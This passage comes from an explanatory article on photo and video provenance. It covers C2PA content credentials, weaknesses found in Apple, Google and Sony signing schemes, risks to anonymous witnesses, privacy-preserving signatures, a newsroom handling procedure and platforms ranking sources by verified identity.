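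| Whom the viewer must trust | Google, the phone's software and C2PA's trust list | Sony's cameras and its verification service | Apple's sensors, servers and clock |

Apple's system requires trust in the fewest parties, but it requires a lot of trust in them. The servers it relies on have had at least one serious flaw, which earned its finder a $150,000 award, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The flaw came to light before Reference Image launched. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that some developers also objected that photographers' anonymity depends on Apple's cloud working as described.

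### How credentials fail

In April 2026, Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. It examines versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard, partly with formal methods, which test mathematically whether a set of rules guarantees what its designers want. C2PA claims only that validators will detect tampering with the credential and changes to the file outside the exclusion range. The paper concludes that neither claim holds. It also finds that C2PA lacks properties that the standard doesn't promise but that the researchers think any such system needs, such as agreement between validators.

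Much of the trouble comes from revocation. Once somebody has misused a key, every other protection depends on withdrawing its certificate, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether that has happened. The standard makes this check optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, so the service could learn which pictures a person is looking at. The usual alternative is to download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals nothing about the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues consider this method more private, but the standard forbids it.

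Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, another validator reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Revoking a certificate can also harm honest photographers whose genuine pictures depend on it. A timestamp could protect pictures they took before the problem began, but only if the timestamp is reliable.

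Signed pictures can't yet prove when they were taken. The timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without invalidating the signature. Validators then display the new date with no hint that it may not be the original. This is a serious weakness because many false pictures are real pictures presented as something else, like the Bulgarian footage that spread as an attack on Netanyahu. A signed photo of an old flood could pass for one of this week's, with a valid credential.

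Location has a similar problem. Google's Pixel 10 Pro keeps it in the exclusion range, which the signature doesn't cover, so an owner can remove it without breaking the signature, but a forger can also rewrite it. Golaszewski and colleagues put a false location into a Pixel photo, and ProofMode's validator displayed it without a warning. They propose extra signatures for such details, which would presumably let owners remove the location but prevent anyone from changing it.

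Some credentials stop working even though nobody has changed the file. Arizona's Secretary of State signed images in a pilot program, and one that passed verification in January 2025 failed a year later. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than that credential lasted. C2PA's certification program has not caught such problems, because it relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code.

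These findings are less serious for everyday use than they sound, because an ordinary person who changes the pixels of a signed photo will still break the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the cryptography is sound. They call provenance a useful partial step but advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro, and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, but version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

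In August 2026, Buchanan found a different weakness. The Pixel's security chip protects the key from theft, but an attacker who takes full control of the phone can make the chip sign any picture without stealing the key. Attestation should catch this, but it mainly detects phones unlocked in the official way. If an attacker breaks in through a security hole, the phone still looks unmodified, and Google's servers issue it keys as usual.

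As a demonstration, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a public validator accepted as an unedited photo from the Pixel's camera app. Buchanan also posted a YouTube video that displayed the note "captured with a camera", which Google seems to have removed soon afterward. Software holes like these eventually get patched. Buchanan argues that patches mostly can't stop attacks on the physical components of phones people already own, although a security update did stop one on a cheap Samsung model.

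Governments and the companies that sell them tools for breaking into phones are best placed to exploit this, since they can collect security holes and keep them secret. Viewers also have the most reason to doubt pictures from these groups.

A forger can avoid all of this by photographing a fake on a screen, and Buchanan predicted before the launch that Apple's design would push attackers toward this method. Apple uses an AI model, which it keeps private, to score how well each reference image fits the physical characteristics of its sensors. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether this scoring tests for photographed screens, though specialist capture apps have tested for them for some time.

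### Why the repairs favor closed devices

An open standard could fix most of these failures, and a company that controls the whole system could fix them more simply. Golaszewski and colleagues proposed some of the open-standard fixes in the table, and the others extend their proposals.

| Failure | Repair in an open standard | Repair by one company |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable timestamps | Refer to the timestamp inside the signed data | Use the company's own clock and sign the time with the picture |
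| Revoked certificates still accepted | Require every validator to check a downloaded list | Cancel single images, or all images from one sensor, centrally |
| Altered locations | Sign removable details separately | Leave the location out of the proof |
| Validators that disagree | Shared tests and independent audits | Let one company define a valid picture |
| Expired credentials | Dependable long-term timestamps | One signature that the company designs to last for decades |
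| A compromised phone | Faster security updates, which help only in part | Sign inside the sensor |
| Photographed screens | Compare the picture with other footage | Add depth sensing to the camera |

Most repairs to an open design need many companies to agree and then update their software. Apple could issue every signature itself and replace the parts of the process it considered weak without persuading anyone else. This is why a closed design can look better in a security review even where an open one would work equally well.

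A compromised phone is the hardest case for an open standard. An intruder with full control of a phone can do anything its owner could do with full control, so the phone can't stop the intruder without also limiting the owner. Signing images in the sensor solves much of this problem because the operating system no longer decides what gets signed. If forgers then turn to photographing screens, the natural response is to have the camera collect more information about the scene, which also makes the camera harder for independent developers to build.

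Owners of older phones would need to buy a new one to use Apple's method, which requires a sensor built for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max and works only with the main camera on those phones. The cheaper model starts at $1,199. Sony charges $24.99 a year for the license that lets a supported camera sign its pictures. Its free plan for reports includes one credit a month, and 30 credits cost $7.99 a month. A freelancer who needs a report for most working days therefore pays about $121 a year for the license and reports, plus the price of the camera.

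Attestation also excludes people who replace their phone's operating system, which they might do to remove tracking or to keep getting security updates after the maker stops sending them. Google's servers will refuse to issue signing keys to a phone once its owner has unlocked it to make that change. Buchanan points out that such owners already lose some banking apps and high-resolution Netflix. Yet the rule can miss the forgers it was meant to stop, because an attacker who secretly breaks into the same model of phone still passes the test.

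A service that relies on attestation could become stricter by requiring the latest update, which would shut out phones whose makers have stopped issuing updates. If someone finds a hardware flaw that no update can fix, the service may have to stop accepting that model. Suppose a million people own the phone and 100 of them forge pictures with it. Blocking the model would stop those 100 but also take signatures away from the other 999,900, who would have to buy a newer phone to get them back.

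The 2026 designs confirm Gregory's 2019 warning about exclusion, at least on cost and modified phones. Gregory credits Apple on other points, because Reference Image works offline and doesn't need location data or the photographer's identity.

### One signal among several

Defenders of Content Credentials answer that a credential is not proof on its own, and that a careful reader combines it with the source's record, other footage and forensic analysis. Golaszewski and colleagues also recommend linking credentials to fact-checking and to services that track reputation.

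A flawed signature can still add useful evidence, as an invented example shows. In the earlier case, where half of all pictures were fake and forgers signed a fifth of the fakes, a signed picture was 29% likely to be fake. Now suppose that independent footage from another phone turns up for 60% of real pictures and 5% of fakes. A picture with matching footage is 8% likely to be fake if we don't know whether it is signed, and 3% likely if it is signed. The footage is stronger evidence than the signature, but adding the signature still cuts the remaining chance of a fake by more than half.

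This works well for newsrooms and courts, where someone has time to combine the evidence. It works less well for a person who sees only a small icon in a feed. It also does little for a lone witness, because without other footage, the only support for the picture is its signature or the witness's word.

Microsoft's study examined which of three methods can be combined: signed credentials, invisible watermarks and soft fingerprints. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard, but the study openly discusses the standard's limits. An invisible watermark hides a small amount of data in the pixels, such as an ID number, and often survives after someone removes the credential. Unlike the exact fingerprint in a signature, a soft fingerprint stays much the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so it can be used to find near matches in a database. But it can also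 match two different pictures.

The researchers considered a file that a company generates and signs in a secure data center, with all three methods applied and linked through databases. They worked out 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Twenty gave high confidence, and in each of these either the credential was present and matched the file, or it was missing but the watermark pointed to a stored copy containing an exact fingerprint that matched the file. The soft fingerprint never gives high confidence by itself, and Microsoft would limit its use to experts who can examine each match.

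The watermark therefore helps when someone strips the credential from a file and changes nothing else. But platforms usually recompress pictures, and a recompressed file no longer matches the exact fingerprint. Even if the watermark still points to the right credential, Microsoft would treat the result as low confidence and wouldn't show it to the public. Microsoft suggests that platforms consider adding their own credential when they change a file, which would add another signer to the chain.

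Microsoft's study also found that a credential added by a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence, because the camera's owner may control the software that writes it. Phones are more secure than ordinary computers, whose owners can usually change any program, and expensive cameras may have protected chips that cheap ones lack. An AI company can currently sign a synthetic image in its data center more securely than a witness can sign a real one on a street with no signal. The study calls for secure signing that works offline and is widely available, but it doesn't explain who would pay for it.

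Credentials can mislead people about real pictures. If someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, the tool will truthfully record that AI modified it. A careless website may then label the whole photo as AI, which would help a politician who wants to dismiss it. Microsoft proposes showing readers where the change is, along with a small copy of the original. This would work well if websites did it, but the study found that platforms display credentials in very different ways.

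It recommends that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. This would spare people many false alarms, but the public would see either a firm result or nothing, which doesn't fit easily with the idea of one signal among several. Experts would still see the weaker signals. Microsoft suggests that if viewers start to distrust pictures without credentials, tools might need to show when they can't determine where a picture came from.

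AI detectors can catch some of the fakes that credentials and watermarks miss, since people who run their own image generators won't add either. Microsoft estimates that its detectors are right about 95% of the time on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. It warns that people will trust a more accurate detector more, so the mistakes it still makes will do more damage. Microsoft also expects governments and organized criminals to be able to defeat credentials, watermarks and fingerprints.

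### Who has credentials in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many pictures carry credentials, but the devices that can sign a photo as they take it are mostly professional cameras and recent high-end phones. Microsoft's study listed Google's Pixel 10, Nikon's Z6 III, Leica's M11-P and Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, among others. Sony offers signing on some Alpha and Cinema Line models, but as of December 2026 the feature still doesn't cover video. Apple has added signing to two phones, but they use its own format, so they don't count as C2PA cameras.

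Fewer people see credentials than the list of supporters suggests. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part in C2PA, and Gregory names OpenAI and TikTok among the companies using the standard. YouTube can show a note that a camera captured a video, as it did for Buchanan's fake. Sony warns that its reports may appear differently on different social networks. Apple lets owners compare the edited photo with the reference image on the phone, and it has promised viewing tools from other companies later. Microsoft expected most files to have no provenance result until C2PA becomes more common.

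So few pictures carry credentials that witnesses with ordinary phones are under almost no pressure yet to provide them. Suppose one genuine picture in ten comes from a device that can sign, the photographer uses the feature half the time, and one credential in five reaches the viewer. Only 1% of genuine pictures then arrive signed. If half of all pictures are fake, the chance that an unsigned one is fake rises from 50% to 50.3%, which nobody would notice.

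Changes in that figure will depend mostly on whether platforms stop stripping credentials and whether companies make cameras sign photos by default. The Pixel 10 already does this, so its owners add to the total automatically. An iPhone owner has to choose Reference mode before taking the picture, and few bystanders will remember to do that when a bridge starts to collapse.

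## Publishing evidence without exposing the witness

Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner needs viewers to believe the footage without the soldiers learning who shot it. But the details that make a recording believable, such as the device, the time, the place and whoever will vouch for it, can also help an investigator identify the witness. Few pictures carry credentials today, so a witness can leave signing off with almost no disadvantage. If audiences come to expect signatures, witnesses will need a way to sign without revealing who they are.

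### What can give a witness away

The most obvious detail that can expose a witness is their name. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, released in January 2024, the main signature has covered hardware and software, and people sign through a separate identity assertion, according to *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body. This protects a witness only if the software omits the identity assertion, and each software maker chooses its own default.

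A credential can also identify the device. Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognize it, and that anyone can link two pictures signed with the same one. Some cameras reveal more. Wondrasek (2026) reports in *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* that the software developer Tim Bray found the camera's serial number in a signed Leica M11 picture. A serial number can lead to the shop that sold the camera, a warranty registration or an insurance policy. A paid signing license like Sony's presumably leaves a payment record too.

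Time and place alone can identify a photographer. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people and found that four rough points in time and space singled out 95% of them. Anyone with the phone company's records could therefore identify a photographer from four signed photos with times and places.

In July 2026, WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examined how an opponent could exploit the details in content credentials. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, which quotes the report at length, describes a government that collects the credentials on an activist photographer's published work and uses them to map months of movements, even if no single file is sensitive.

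Checking a credential can also leave a trace. A camera may contact a timestamp service when it signs a picture, and a validator may contact a server when somebody opens it. That server can log the person's internet address and rough location, the time, and the item viewed. The C2PA standard doesn't require anyone to ask for consent or disclose the log. If an editor checks a clip on Tuesday and publishes it on Thursday, the log shows that the newsroom had it two days before publication. If the witness checked it earlier to make sure the signature worked, the log may lead someone to the witness's home.

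### The filmmaker's clip

*Reclaiming Trust Together* (WITNESS, 2026) contains seven fictional scenarios, and about thirty experts reviewed the report, according to WITNESS. In one scenario, a documentary filmmaker's foreign distributors require editing software that supports C2PA. She enters her name, email address and country when the software asks for them during setup. The software then adds her account details to the credential of every file she exports. She could switch this off, but the setting is in an advanced panel she has never opened and is worded for people who already know the standard.

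For most of the year this does no harm, because she puts her name on her films anyway. Late in production she happens to film a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organization abroad, but she exports it as usual, which attaches her name to the file.

Suppose the witness notices an hour later that the file's credential includes her name. If she deletes only her name, the signature may no longer verify, which would make the clip look tampered with. Deleting the whole credential removes her name from the file, but if the software also added an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the credential, anyone who can read the watermark may recover her name.

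She could instead turn the setting off and export again, but the new file might still contain the camera's credential. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Event Recap* describes a demonstration in which Adobe's editing program Premiere included the credentials of all the source files in the exported video. If her camera signs everything with one certificate, an investigator can compare the anonymous clip's certificate with those on films she has released under her own name. In the same demonstration, Premiere let users add an identity. The scenario's default is therefore invented, but a software maker could create it by changing one setting.

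Even careful people can fail. Suppose a human rights organization documents war crimes and leaves its staff's names out of the footage. Where its workers are safer, it signs its videos under its own name, because courts and monitoring bodies trust signed material. Both sets of files carry the same tool's signature. An opponent who finds the tool in the public archive can match it to the anonymous footage, and then needs to know only who works in that area. If, for illustration, the tool had 3,000 users worldwide, 12 of them in the region and two near the village, the signature would hide its user among only two people, however good the cryptography was.

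In the other scenarios that Techdirt describes, a local outlet's secret partnership with a foreign one is discovered, and investigators trace an anonymous video producer and a reporter who exposed official wrongdoing. Phillips (2026), in *When AI Transparency Tools Might Endanger Human Rights*, mentions someone who could not get a job verifying content because a government disliked their politics. WITNESS sorts the routes to harm into misuse by regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and careless implementation. The filmmaker's story is the easiest to believe because it requires only carelessness. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, a 2025 talk, argued that poor newsroom practices could also reveal the identity, location or equipment of journalists in dangerous places.

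### How investigators have found people so far

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, printed a classified report and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept gave the government a copy while checking whether it was genuine. Officials noticed creases in the copy, which suggested that someone had folded a printout and carried it out. They found from their records that six people had printed the report, and that only Winner had email contact with the site on her work computer. A judge later sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

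After The Intercept published the pages, security researchers found faint yellow dots on them. Many color laser printers add such dots to every page, and these encoded the printer's serial number and a printing time of 6:20 a.m. on May 9. The FBI's affidavit did not mention the dots, and the other evidence was enough.

In December 2012, location data in an iPhone photo revealed where the software entrepreneur John McAfee was hiding from Belizean police, who wanted to question him about a neighbor's killing. Vice magazine had published the photo of him without removing the coordinates, which put him in Guatemala. McAfee first said he had faked them, then admitted they were real. Guatemalan police arrested him within days.

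Investigators have also identified a person from footage when the file itself held no useful data. During the protests in Philadelphia in May 2020, a news helicopter filmed a masked woman setting fire to police cars. Other pictures showed her tattoo and the slogan on her T-shirt. FBI agents found the shirt on Etsy, where a customer from Philadelphia had left a review. Her username led them to other profiles and then to her employer's website, which showed the same tattoo. Unlike the witness in the opening example, she had committed a crime, but the same search would work on someone who had only filmed the fire. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* reports that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have used surveillance of protests as evidence against activists and human rights defenders.

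None of these cases involved signed provenance, so leaving signing off does not make a witness anonymous, and some of the danger that people attribute to credentials already exists. Signing would make identification more certain. McAfee could briefly claim that he had forged his coordinates, which he couldn't have done if his phone had signed them. Signing would also make identification faster. FBI agents followed a chain of clues from a shirt to an employer, whereas software could search an index of credentials for one certificate in seconds. Finally, a company would hold records linking certificates to devices, and a court could order it to hand them over.

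The Intercept exposed its source partly by showing the government the document to check that it was authentic. A newsroom that can check a signature privately has less reason to show a sensitive file to anyone else. This works for a signed video but not for a printout, which loses any signature the original file had.

### The 2019 warnings

WITNESS had foreseen much of this before C2PA existed. Its *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019; "ticks" are checkmarks) draws on interviews with 21 people who developed, studied or used tools that authenticate a picture at capture, and lists fourteen dilemmas. The introduction borrows David Collingridge's 1980 idea that a technology's effects are hard to predict before people use it widely and hard to change afterward. The table compares the list with the situation in December 2026.

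| Dilemma in 2019 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Who can take part | Open: signing needs a recent phone or a professional camera |
| 2. Surveillance | Partly answered: a camera can sign without a name or location, but other leaks remain |
| 3. Some voices chilled, others strengthened | Open: nobody seems to have counted the witnesses who stay away |
| 4. Checkmarks that fail or work too well | Open: validators disagree, and platforms display results differently |
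| 5. Access to justice | Open: American rule-makers keep postponing the issue |
| 6. Places with poor connections | Partly answered: Apple's Reference Image works offline |
| 7. Pressure on newsrooms | Here already: outlets can sign their work, but checking other people's takes experts |
| 8. Platforms' own measures | Partly answered: YouTube can show that a camera took a video, but most uploads lose their credentials |
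| 9. Who stores the data | Open: outside services can collect and index credentials |
| 10. Complex and misleading technology | Partly answered: independent researchers have tested C2PA and found serious flaws |
| 11. Understanding and appealing results | Open: Apple keeps its fraud-scoring model private |
| 12. Older hardware | Open: Apple's method needs a new sensor |
| 13. Modified phones | Answered by exclusion: Google refuses them signing keys |
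| 14. Trust in blockchains | Mostly bypassed: Google, Sony and Apple don't depend on them |

Engineers have made the most progress on the narrow problem of signing media without a name, and much less on helping people who lack the right device. The 2019 report gave the example of a company that built authentication into American police body cameras, so an officer's footage came with proof of authenticity and a protester's didn't. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, an early list of possible harms, also warned that buyers might set prices in ways that shut out people who can't use the tools consistently, for privacy or other reasons.

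### Signing without a name

Castellanos and Santos (2026) argue in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that any legal protection for authentic evidence should cover how a file was made without revealing who made it. The cryptography for this exists, although most of it isn't in products yet.

The simplest protection is redaction, where an editor blanks out an entry such as the location. The signature stays valid because the signed claim contains only the entry's fingerprint. That fingerprint remains after redaction, so the entry needs random padding, as the records in a life log do, to stop anyone from guessing the location and checking the guess. Redaction also leaves the camera's certificate in place, so pictures from the same camera can still be linked. An alternative is encryption, which C2PA illustrates with the example of hiding details of the capture device from everyone without the key.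 An editor with the key could still read them, as could anyone who seized the key.

Apple's shared signature hides each photographer among all the others. That group is large because the phone is an ordinary consumer product, and the witness needs no special skill to hide in it. A specialist human rights app, by contrast, may mark its user as an activist. The weakness of Apple's approach is that everyone must trust that its servers keep no record of who sent what.

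Google uses a new certificate for each picture on the Pixel 10, so a viewer can't link two pictures by their certificates. But Paquin points out that Google, as the issuer, can still recognize every certificate. The system therefore protects against a stalker or a foreign intelligence service, but a government could get around this protection by serving Google with a court order.

A witness who wants to keep even the issuer from tracing a picture needs a different kind of signature. A group signature shows that some member of a group signed a file but not which one, though in the usual design a manager can find out. In one of Paquin's examples, a photographer documents abuses for a news agency. The agency wants readers to know that the picture came from its network, but it would prefer to be unable to identify the photographer, so that no court could force it to. Paquin favors a related scheme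 called BBS for cases like this. The agency signs a credential containing several facts about the photographer, who can then prove one of them ("works for this agency") as often as necessary without creating a link between the proofs.

Paquin's other favored method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a simple version, a trusted group has two members, Amina and Ben. Each has a secret number x and a public key y = g^x, where g is a public number. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so calculating y from x is easy but calculating x from y is practically impossible.

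To sign a picture in her own name, Amina picks a random number r and calculates t = g^r. She computes a third number, the challenge c, from the picture and t, and then publishes t and s = r + cx. Anyone can check that

g^s = t · y^c

The equation holds because both sides equal g^(r + cx). A forger without x could satisfy it only by choosing c and s first and calculating a t to fit. The forger can't do that here, because c depends on t.

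Amina hides which of them signed by publishing two such equations, one with her public key and one with Ben's. The two challenges must now add up to a number computed from the picture and both values of t. Amina doesn't know Ben's secret, so she picks c and s for his equation first and works backward to t. Her own challenge is then whatever remains of the total, and she answers it with her own secret. Both equations check, and nobody can tell which one she worked out backward. Ben doesn't have to cooperate or even know that she used his key.

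This method needs a thousand equations for a thousand members, so practical systems use more compact proofs. Paquin's prototype starts from a normal C2PA file and replaces the camera's signature with a proof that the picture hasn't changed, that the certificate was valid when somebody anonymized the file, and that a trusted authority issued the certificate. The proof can also hide which authority issued it, which is useful because the name of a rare camera brand would narrow the search. Current checking software can't read the resulting file.

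Ryan (2026), in *Semantic Non-Assembly*, objects that zero-knowledge proofs take seconds to minutes on the kind of chip a camera contains. This is a good argument against making the proof when the picture is taken. It matters less for Paquin's design, because a newsroom could make the proof later on an ordinary computer, as long as somebody gets the original there safely.

Ryan's own proposal, *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), avoids such proofs by dividing the information among several organizations. The camera sends an encrypted identifier and a fingerprint of the picture to a server. The server can't read the identifier, so it forwards the identifier to the camera's maker, which confirms that the camera is genuine without seeing the picture. A ledger run by press freedom and fact-checking groups then stores the fingerprint with no camera details. The encrypted identifier comes with a reference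 to a set of keys that more than 1,000 cameras share, so the reference doesn't identify a particular camera.

The design protects a photographer if any one of these parties leaks its data, but not if the maker and the server combine theirs. The protection may be weaker than that, because in the February 2026 specification the maker also receives a fingerprint of the whole record, and the record ends up on the public ledger. A maker that kept a log of these fingerprints could apparently fingerprint each public record until one matched. Ryan writes in a later paper that the working version relies partly on audits of the organizations involved. So far Ryan has tested a prototype on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The ledger also stores an exact fingerprint of the pixels, so a copy that a social network has recompressed wouldn't match unless somebody had registered that version too.

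| Protection | Who could still trace the witness through the signature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anyone who can recognize the camera's certificate | Removes context that viewers might want |
| One signature for all (Apple) | Apple, if its server protections failed | Works only on the newest expensive iPhones |
| One-use certificates (Pixel 10) | The issuer | Needs a steady supply of certificates |
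| Group signature | The group's manager, in the usual design | The manager becomes a target |
| BBS | Nobody | Not part of C2PA's standard |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Current checking software can't read it |
| Birthmark | The maker and the server together | Exists only as a prototype |

The entry "nobody" applies only to the signature. A reflection in a window or a voice behind the camera can still identify the person filming.

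### When somebody steals a key

Anonymity makes it harder to deal with forgers. When someone steals a camera's key, the normal response is to revoke the camera's certificate. But if nobody can tell which pictures came from that camera, nobody can separate its fakes from everyone else's genuine pictures.

In an invented example, 1,000 cameras share a key and each has signed 200 pictures. A thief uses the key to sign 50 fakes. Revoking the key discredits the fakes, but also 200,000 genuine pictures. If the key stays valid, the average signed picture is still very unlikely to be fake, but a forger will choose the subjects that matter most. With only ten cameras per key, revoking it would discredit only 2,000 genuine pictures, but each photographer would have only nine others to hide among. Ryan estimates that getting the secrets out of one camera would cost over $100,000, which would keep out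 most forgers but not a government.

A system can stop a stolen key from signing new fakes without identifying anyone. The signer can also prove that their certificate isn't on the current list of revoked ones. Or certificates can expire after a day, and the issuer can stop renewing a stolen one. Neither method helps with fakes the thief made before anyone noticed the theft. To withdraw those, somebody must be able to recognize every picture the stolen key signed, and they could use the same ability to recognize a dissident's pictures.

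Some group signatures let an authority respond to a theft by publishing a code that makes all of one member's signatures recognizable, including old ones. If the member still has copies of the pictures at home, police who obtain the code can prove that the pictures all carry that member's signature. Gregory explains that Apple can revoke every image from one sensor, so its system must also be able to group images by sensor in some way, even though outsiders can't.

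The best compromise may be to require organizations in several countries to agree before anyone can link a camera's pictures. The trustees of a life log could share its key similarly. Requiring agreement between countries wouldn't satisfy a witness who fears all of them, and it would be slow during an election. For the riskiest footage, it seems better to accept that nobody can withdraw old fakes and to rely on other evidence as well as the signature.

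### Capture apps and editors

The apps that human rights groups built give witnesses more control than a camera does. ProofMode collects sensor data, signs the picture and records whether anyone has changed it. It was built to keep this proof in separate files, so a witness can publish the picture and send the proof only to an editor or a lawyer. Tella encrypts its data and hides pictures from the phone's main gallery, so someone glancing through the phone won't find them.

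Both depend on the witness having the app ready. WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* notes that people may forget to open it or not realize that they are filming something important. They may also be using a disposable phone. In some places, having the app is dangerous because police who find it will ask why it is there. A feature built into every phone avoids both problems.

An older way to protect witnesses needs no new technology. A witness gives the file to an editor who knows them, the editor checks it, and the outlet publishes it under its own name. Readers can then judge the clip by the outlet's record. If one in 200 of the clips it vouches for turns out to be fake, they can treat the next one as 0.5% likely to be fake. In the earlier example, where half of all pictures were fake, a picture with a camera signature still had a 9% chance of being fake, even when forgers managed to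 sign only one fake in twenty. A good editor's check can therefore be stronger evidence than a camera signature, and the editor can also ask the witness what happened before the recording began.

An outlet that publishes a witness's clip can add its own signature, so that nobody can pass off a different clip as its work. But the outlet then knows who the witness is, and a court, a hacker or a dishonest employee may obtain the name. The method also works badly for a bystander who knows no journalists, in a country where people trust only outlets that share their politics, or for a small local newsroom whose years of accurate reporting are little known outside its town.

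### A procedure for a newsroom

These steps draw on the leaks and failures above. The order matters because several of the mistakes are impossible to undo.

1. Tell sources in advance how to send material. Ask for the original file over an encrypted channel, and ask them not to check it with an online validator first.
2. Open the file on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. Save an untouched, encrypted copy, record its fingerprint and let as few colleagues as possible see it.
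3. List everything that identifies the source. Look at the credential, the ordinary metadata, the certificate, any serial number and any embedded thumbnail, which may show a face that somebody later blurred. Read the credential with a validator that works offline.
4. List what the picture itself gives away, such as the angle, reflections, voices and the number of people who could have stood there. If only three people were in the room, no signature scheme will protect the one who filmed.
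5. Check the event through independent evidence. Don't upload the full clip to a search engine or a deepfake detector that may keep it. For a comment from the people it accuses, describe what it shows instead of sending them a copy.
6. Agree with the source on what to publish and what risk remains. They may know that the time alone would identify them, or that a neighbor saw them at the window.
7. Make a new file for publication. Crop it, blur faces, replace voices and leave out the exact time if necessary. Switch off the option that carries over old credentials, and retype leaked documents so that printer dots and creases don't appear.
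8. Sign the new file with the newsroom's key and explain in the article what reporters checked. A sentence such as "we examined the original file and spoke with the person who filmed it" may be enough, unless even that narrows the field.
9. Have a colleague who wasn't involved download the published copy and look for names, locations, thumbnails and watermarks. Publishing software may have added the reporter's own details.
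10. Decide who keeps the original and for how long. A court may need it years later, and police may raid the office next week. One option is to leave the encrypted copy with a lawyer abroad and get a timestamp for its fingerprint, so that the newsroom can later show that the file existed by that date.

The newsroom's signature on the new version doesn't prove that a camera captured it, because the newsroom has removed that proof. If the clip becomes important enough, an outside expert can examine the original in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Once checking software supports zero-knowledge proofs, a newsroom could instead publish the camera's proof without the camera's certificate.

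### A reporter known only by a key

Unlike a one-time witness, a pseudonymous reporter needs readers to recognize them from one report to the next, so some linkability is useful. The first version of the C2PA standard allowed for pseudonymous and anonymous signers. Paquin describes the simplest method for someone like the street artist Banksy. The reporter creates a key pair, signs their own certificate with no authority involved, and publishes the certificate somewhere readers already associate with the pseudonym, such as a website. The reporter then signs every later report with the same key.

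The signature shows that this report comes from the same person as the previous ones, or at least from someone with the same key. If forty earlier reports held up, readers have a reason to believe the next. The signature doesn't show that a camera took a picture or that the reporter is honest. If a platform deletes the reporter's account, the reporter can open another and sign the first post with the same key, so readers can link it to the earlier reports. An impostor can copy the name and the profile picture but can't produce the signature. An ordinary validator will still show the signer as unrecognized because the certificate isn't on a trust list, so readers need to know where to find the key.

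The key should sign only finished work, never raw camera files, since a camera's certificate could connect the pseudonym to a device. The website could also reveal who is behind the pseudonym, because the company that registered its address may know who paid for it. An investigator can attribute everything the key signs to one person, so one mistake exposes the whole record. When only a handful of people could have made a recording, it is safer for a reporter to pass it to an editor without signing it.

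Police with a stolen key could publish false reports under the reporter's pseudonym or lure sources. The reporter can prepare by creating a second key pair at the start, keeping its private key in another place, and publishing a fingerprint of the second public key alongside the first public key. If police seize the phone, the reporter announces the second public key. Readers check it against the published fingerprint, which police who hold only the first key can't match. A friend abroad can also keep a message, signed in advance, that tells readers to stop trusting the first key. None of this helps if the police force the reporter to give up both keys before the friend hears of the arrest.

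The reporter can also use the key to reveal their identity later. After leaving the country, they can sign a statement that gives their legal name, and so claim years of work that nobody could previously trace to them.

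## Ranking sources by verified identity

A reporter known only by a key depends on readers to look up the key, and most people scrolling through a feed won't. A platform could check the reporter for them and put a mark beside the name, or show trusted accounts to more people. Either way, the audience judges the picture less and relies more on the platform's judgment of the speaker.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued for this shift at the end of 2025. He expected platforms to get worse at recognizing AI content as it improved, and thought "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. Camera makers could do this by signing pictures at capture. TechSpot's *Instagram CEO says in the age of AI* reported that his list of tasks for Instagram included "Surface credibility signals about who's posting". In the meantime, he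 advised creators to post raw, unflattering pictures as evidence that they are real. He expected AI to copy that look too, after which people would have to pay attention to who is speaking.

The technology writer Om Malik read this as a bid for power, arguing in *What is Instagram's Adam Mosseri really saying in his year-end memo?* (2026) that Instagram no longer hoped to beat AI with better content and now "wants to be the referee". Mosseri replied that this was "an overstatement", because most social networks would show such signals and the best proof that a camera took a picture would have to be industry-wide. Malik remained concerned in his follow-up, *Who decides what's real in the age of AI?* (2026), which describes social networks moving from posts by friends, to posts on subjects people like, to posts from sources the platform trusts. Meta, which owns Instagram, has also promoted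 its own AI characters, so it would be judging authenticity while profiting from synthetic posts.

Ranking sources by verified identity probably appeals to platforms largely because it is cheaper than reviewing what they post. If an account posts 1,000 clips a year and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, checking them takes 250 hours. Checking the owner's passport takes a few minutes, once. But a passport check doesn't show whether the clips are real. It helps only if somebody also tracks how reliable the owner has been, or if the owner has something to lose when a clip turns out to be fake.

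### What a checkmark certifies

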